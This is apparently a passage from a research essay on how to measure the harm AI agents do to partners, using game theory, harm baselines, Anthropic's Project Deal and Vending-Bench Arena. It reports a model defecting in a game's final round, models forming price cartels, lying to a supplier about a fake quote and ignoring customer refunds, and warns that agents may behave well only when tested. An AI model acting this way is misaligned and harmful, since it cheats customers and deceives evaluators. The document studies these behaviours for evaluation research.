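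Panel members often stand in for real partners, and an imperfect copy of a fixed strategy may be good enough. Ganzfried and Sun prove that if a model of the opponent is off by less than ε/(MN) on the probability of every action, the agent's expected payoff is off by less than ε, where M is the largest possible absolute payoff and N is the number of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, a copy that is within one percentage point on each action gives the partner's loss to within 0.03 per round. The result doesn't apply to learners, because a small early difference can lead a learner to a very different strategy.

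A finite panel, however carefully chosen, gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Searching for the competent learner that loses the most would probably fall short too, as searches for the best exploiter often do. A large loss on the panel is evidence that the agent can do serious harm, but a small loss may only mean that the panel doesn't include the partners the agent would hurt.

Chance can exaggerate the largest measured loss, as it does with exploitability. The evaluator can correct for this by choosing the partner that lost the most in one set of runs and measuring that partner's loss in a new set.

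### Behaviour that changes after the test

An agent may also treat its partners differently after a test than during it. *M3-Bench* includes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two language models that could exchange messages and knew when the game would end. Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and kept up a friendly tone, but defected in the tenth. An evaluator who stopped after nine rounds would have recorded no harm.

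The model's stated reasons changed before its behaviour did. Another language model rated how self-interested those reasons were, and the rating rose from 34 out of 100 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Stated reasons can therefore serve as an early warning, although Xie and colleagues caution that they may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

This agent was responding to the end of the game, not to being tested, but an agent that can recognise its test partners or the format of a test could behave well only when tested. For agents that will deal with the same partners repeatedly, Xie and colleagues recommend ending the interaction at a random time, so that there is no known last round to exploit. An evaluator could do the same in tests and could also calculate partner loss from records of the agent's real dealings, much as the pricing audit does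 for regret. Those records show what the partners earned, but the evaluator would have to estimate what they would have earned in the baseline case.

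## When a partner's loss counts as harm

A chess player who wins, a shop that undercuts its neighbour and a buyer who bargains well all leave someone else worse off, but few people would say that any of them did harm. The partner's loss can be positive in all three cases, so using it to measure harm seems to mean counting skill and competition as harmful.

The measure only has to record the partner's loss. The evaluator judges whether that loss is harm by a separately stated standard, such as whether the partner agreed to a contest, or whether the agent lied, broke a promise or kept something it owed. By that standard, losing at chess is not harm, but losing money to a seller who refuses to refund a faulty item is. People who disagree about the standard can still use the same payoffs.

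Keeping the two steps apart also helps because harm is hard to define. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved concepts.

The separation is incomplete, though, because choosing a baseline already means judging what the partner could expect. An evaluator should therefore publish the partner's payoff and the loss against more than one baseline.

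### Four baselines for one extortioner

The partner's payoff could be compared with four obvious baselines: what the partner would get if the agent were absent, what it would get if an ordinary agent took the agent's place, its security level, and its payoff under a fair or cooperative outcome.

The factor-3 extortioner shows how much depends on the choice. A partner who always cooperates with it gets 1.91 per round. The table shows gains as negative losses. It assumes that a partner with nobody to play gets 0, as the students in the extortion experiment would have, and that the partner keeps cooperating no matter whom it plays.

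| Baseline | Partner's payoff in the baseline | Partner's loss with the extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent absent, no game | 0 | −1.91 |
| Always-defect in the agent's place | 0 | −1.91 |
| Tit-for-tat in the agent's place | 3 | 1.09 |
| Security level, the same as mutual defection | 1 | −0.91 |
| Mutual cooperation | 3 | 1.09 |

Even a comparison with "an ordinary agent" can come out positive or negative, depending on which agent counts as ordinary. The extortioner behaves the same way in every row.

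### The agent absent

Economists use the first baseline to put a price on social cost. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to learning agents. They are working on a problem that AI safety researchers had listed as open in 2018, which is how to measure the social harm that agents do in a shared environment. One of their tools is the Clarke pivot payment, a charge on each agent:

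payment = best total value the others could reach without the agent − total value the others get with it.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 10, 7 and 4, and bid those amounts. The first bidder wins and pays 7, because without that bidder the painting would have gone to the second, who values it at 7. The other two pay nothing, because their taking part doesn't change who gets the painting. Ng and colleagues describe the payment as covering "the exact social harm" an agent causes the others.

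The auction is an example of a social cost without wrongdoing. The second bidder misses out on the painting because somebody else wanted it more. The charge makes the winner take that cost into account, but it doesn't imply that outbidding a rival is wrong.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what else to remove from the comparison when the agent is removed. Ng and colleagues also discuss a sale between one buyer and one seller. Suppose the seller owns a good that is worth 30 to the seller and 20 to the buyer. The best decision is not to trade. But the Clarke rule removes only the seller's preferences and leaves the good available, so the buyer's best outcome "without" the seller is to receive the good, worth 20. The seller would owe 20 for keeping its own property. If the seller had really been absent, the good would have been too, and the buyer would have lost nothing.

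The same ambiguity affects the extortioner. If the agent's absence means there is no game, the partner gets 0, so the 1.91 it earns against the extortioner is a gain of 1.91. If only the agent's preferences are absent, the partner's best outcome is 5, from defecting against a cooperator, so the same 1.91 is a loss of 3.09. An evaluator who uses this baseline needs to say which goods, customers and opportunities would remain if the agent left.

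### An ordinary agent in its place

The second baseline is close to the leading philosophical account of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned this account into a formula that compares the outcome with that of a default action or policy, which need not be inaction. The default might be a placebo when judging a new drug, or standard clinical practice when judging a negligent medical decision.

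For a single case, their measure is

harm = expected value of max(0, payoff under the default − actual payoff).

The maximum prevents gains in some cases from cancelling losses in others. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients and two treatments that each raise survival to 80%. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. The survival rates match because the second treatment also saves more of the patients who would otherwise have died.

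An average over a panel of partners has the same weakness as the survival rate. If an agent leaves half its partners 1 point better off than an ordinary agent would and the other half 1 point worse off, the average partner loss is zero. But the formula from Richens and colleagues gives an expected harm of 0.5 and an expected benefit of 0.5.

One objection to the counterfactual comparison concerns losses that would have happened anyway. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a camp, believing it to be a rebel base. The camp actually holds refugees, all of whom the rebels next door were about to kill. The refugees are no worse off than they would have been without the bombing, so by a plain comparison the drone did them no harm, although it killed them. Richens and colleagues accept that complicated cases need a version of their measure that accounts for how the outcome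 came about.

This problem can easily arise in markets. If every seller ignores refund requests, a customer who gets no refund from one seller would have got none from another. The customer's loss is therefore zero when measured against how an ordinary seller behaves.

### The security level and the fair outcome

Beckers and colleagues avoid the problem by separating two conditions. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome whose value to that person is below a default level. The default is a stated level of well-being and doesn't have to be the result of an alternative action. To decide what caused the outcome, they can keep some facts as they actually were while changing the event. In the drone case, the rebels did not kill the refugees. If that fact stays fixed and the bombing is removed, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. Death is also far below any plausible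 default.

The causal condition also excludes some losses from counting as harm. In rock-paper-scissors with the forfeit action, a partner who forfeits loses 1 whatever the agent plays. The partner's payoff is below the game's value, but the agent could not have changed that, so it did not harm the partner.

Either the security level or the cooperative outcome can serve as the default. A best response earns at least the security level against any agent, so under that default no agent, including the extortioner, harms a partner that replies well. Measured against the security level, the steered language model lost 0.90, but the students who faced the strong extortioner gained about 0.3.

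A cooperative baseline is more demanding. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) use one in *LOPT* to measure externalities, the effects on others that an agent's own reward doesn't include. They take the highest total payoff the agents could reach together and subtract the total they would get if one agent acted as it actually does while the others followed the best joint plan. They propose to charge the agent for the difference, much as a carbon tax charges for pollution.

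In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two cooperators get 6 in total. If one defects, the total falls to 5, so the externality is 1. This change in total payoff understates the partner's loss of 3 because the defector's gain of 2 offsets most of it. A charge of 1 would also be too small to deter a lone defector, which would still have 4, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. A charge equal to the partner's loss would leave it with 2 and remove the temptation.

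The cooperative baseline also blurs the line between harming a partner and failing to help one. A player who refuses to cooperate with a stranger denies the stranger a benefit, but people disagree about whether that is harm. Some games also have more than one fair outcome. When one player prefers the opera and the other prefers football, going to either one together gives one of them a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

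Beckers and colleagues don't choose between these defaults in their definition of harm. They regard this as an advantage, since people who disagree about harm often disagree about which default to use. In one of their examples, an automated system misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with a diagnosis by a human doctor, who would probably have found the tumour. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy overall and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. The definition only makes this disagreement precise, so whoever sets the default largely decides whether the death counts as harm. Evaluators therefore have a reason to set the default before seeing the results.

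### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers a test with real people and belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco for a week-long market in second-hand goods. Claude, the company's AI model, asked each person what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person then got an agent with a $100 budget and instructions based on the interview. The agents posted listings and haggled with each other on Slack, and nobody could step in once they had started.

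The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The losses of Haiku's users were hypothetical, because people exchanged goods based on only one run, an all-Opus one that produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

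Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18, and to other Opus agents at $18.63. The two averages can cover different items, so we can't count the whole $5.55 gap as a loss to Haiku's users. Anthropic also looked at 161 items that sold in at least two of the runs. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12.

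A same-model baseline can measure either what a buyer loses by having a weaker agent or what the buyer loses by facing a stronger one. The $2.45 figure measures the first loss, because it comes from giving the buyer Opus instead of Haiku. The $2.68 figure comes from giving the seller Haiku instead of Opus, and it is the closest to partner loss. Comparing $24.18 with $18.63 also measures the first loss, since the seller has Opus in both cases.

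The absent-agent baseline gives the opposite result. Without the Opus seller, the buyer would have kept the money and gone without the item, or bought a different one. If the buyer's agent paid less than the item was worth to its user, the user gained from the deal even at the higher price. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, so their agents created some trades that otherwise wouldn't have happened.

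One participant's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku handled the sale and for $65 when Opus did. Suppose the bike was worth $80 to the buyer and the seller would have accepted anything above $30.

| Baseline | What happens in the baseline | Buyer's loss at $65 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller absent | No purchase | −$15 |
| Haiku selling instead of Opus | Price of $38 | $27 |
| Buyer's security level | Buyer refuses to trade | −$15 |
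| Even split of the gains | Price of $55 | $10 |

The first and third rows agree because a buyer who can always refuse is in the same position as a buyer with no seller. They would differ if the buyer could not refuse, and in Project Deal the people themselves could not. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Compared with buying nothing, he may have lost most of what he paid, although no agent had taken advantage of him.

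### Why asking the losing side is not enough

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction with the deals didn't differ significantly either.

The loss exists only in comparison with a deal that did not take place, and a buyer who sees a price of $65 has little reason to think of $38. Judging a deal fair means finding the price reasonable for the item, and prices a few dollars apart can all look reasonable.

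Participants in this experiment could compare their outcomes, because Anthropic showed them their results from all four runs before they completed the survey, without saying which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the set of deals Opus had made and 11 preferred Haiku's. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about a third of the time.

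These results don't prove that people can't detect such losses, because the sample was small, the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. An average near 4 could also hide high and low ratings that cancel out. But the disadvantage showed up in the prices and not in the fairness ratings, so an evaluator who relied on complaints or satisfaction scores would have missed it. To measure such losses, an evaluator has to calculate the payoffs from the record of trades.

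### Vending-Bench Arena

Participants in Project Deal met at most one counterparty per deal. In a market with customers and competitors, one action can make one group worse off and another better off. This happens constantly in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation from the San Francisco startup Andon Labs in which a language model manages a vending machine for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes it as a test of running a business profitably over very long periods. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines and can email each other. The score is the agent's own money.

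Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 competed. Only Fable 5 initiated agreements to fix prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered presenting it as "market stabilization". It also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate, and it told a supplier about a cheaper quote that did not exist.

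Fable 5 finished behind both rivals, so its own balance was a poor measure of its conduct. Andon Labs warns against drawing strong conclusions from one evaluation, and five runs is a small sample. In separate business simulations outside the Arena, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

A later round included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Reece (2026), summarising a press account, the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others accepted, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

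The agreement harms customers, while breaking it mainly harms rivals. If competition would have brought the price down to $1.70, the floor costs customers $0.45 per bottle. When Sol breaks the agreement, its customers save one cent per bottle, but a rival that keeps its word can lose sales that would each have made it $0.65. Compared with keeping to the floor, Sol has harmed its rivals and slightly helped its customers, but compared with independent pricing, it has still cost its customers $0.44 per bottle.

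Refunds are a simpler case because the obvious baseline for harm is what the seller owed. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Andon Labs found that Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while Sol paid $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. The refund totals alone don't show how much each agent left unpaid, since one may have sold more faulty items than the other.

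The table shows who would normally gain and lose from four kinds of conduct in such a market. The baseline in the second row is that everybody keeps the agreement. In the other rows, it is that sellers price independently and pay the refunds they owe.

| Agent's conduct | Customers | Rival sellers | Agent's own balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees on a price floor and keeps it | Lose | Gain | Rises |
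| Undercuts the floor by a cent | Gain slightly | Lose sales | Rises |
| Ignores refund requests | Lose | Little change | Rises |
| Competes with lower prices | Gain | Lose sales | Rises if extra sales make up for the lower margin |

The last row describes the competition that the objection was meant to protect. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that GPT-5.5 won an Arena round simply by offering lower prices. Its rivals lost money relative to any baseline without it, but that loss would count as harm under few standards, and the customers were better off. A single figure for all partners would combine the rivals' losses with the customers' gains, so an evaluator should report the two groups separately.

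Counting acts of misconduct doesn't reliably measure harm either. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. A standard based on honesty would count each broken truce against the agent as a broken promise. But if the truce was a price cartel, breaking it may have benefited everyone who bought a drink.

The customers in these tests are simulated, and Fable 5 cited this as a reason not to pay one of them. No real person lost money, but the losses are still evidence of what an agent might do to real customers. However, a model that knows it is in a simulation may behave differently outside one.

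### Taking a loss for gain and inflicting it for its own sake

Every behavior in the table could raise the agent's balance. An exploiting agent causes losses because it gains from them, and only when it does. A spiteful agent would accept a lower balance to make its partner worse off.

Richens and colleagues provide a way to express the difference. They give an agent a weight for harm aversion. A positive weight means that it will accept a lower payoff for the person it serves in order to avoid harm, zero means that it is indifferent to harm, and a negative weight makes it "harm seeking". The idea carries over to an agent with a payoff of its own. Let g be what the agent gains from an action, L what its partner loses, and s the weight the agent puts on that loss. The agent takes the action if

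g + s × L > 0.

For a pure exploiter, s is zero. For a spiteful agent it is positive, and for a considerate one it is negative.

An exploiter and a spiteful agent are indistinguishable in a zero-sum game, because both do best by making the partner lose as much as possible. The same is true in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting both raises the agent's payoff and lowers the partner's. A test for spite needs a choice in which hurting the partner lowers the agent's own payoff, such as giving up 1 point to make the partner lose 3. An exploiter would decline, but an agent that values each point of the partner's loss at more than a third of a point of its own would accept.

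Even then, a costly attack may have a motive other than spite. The students who resisted the strong extortioner gave up 1.1 cents for every 2.9 they took from it, a trade that a spiteful person would make if they gave the partner's loss a weight above 0.38. But the students were probably responding to unfair treatment, since students cooperated far more with the generous programs. An evaluator can check for this by giving the agent the same choice with a partner that has always cooperated. The agent also has to know how much money the choice will cost it. Otherwise, it may hurt its partner at a loss only because it misjudged its own interests, as Fable 5 may have done with its cartels.

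Scoring can also produce spiteful behaviour without any hostility. If an evaluator rewards an agent for its lead over a single rival instead of its own balance, the rival's loss counts as much as the agent's gain, so s is 1. Such an agent will spend up to a dollar to make its rival lose a dollar.

The partner loses the same amount whatever the agent's motive, so the loss can be measured without knowing the motive. But a regulator or designer who wants to prevent the loss does need to know it. In a prisoner's dilemma where an agent gains g = 2 by defecting against a cooperator, who loses L = 3, a charge equal to the partner's loss deters an exploiter, because defecting would leave it 1 point worse off. An agent that also values the partner's loss, with a weight of 0.5, still defects because it values the act at 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. The charge would have to exceed 3.5 to deter this agent.
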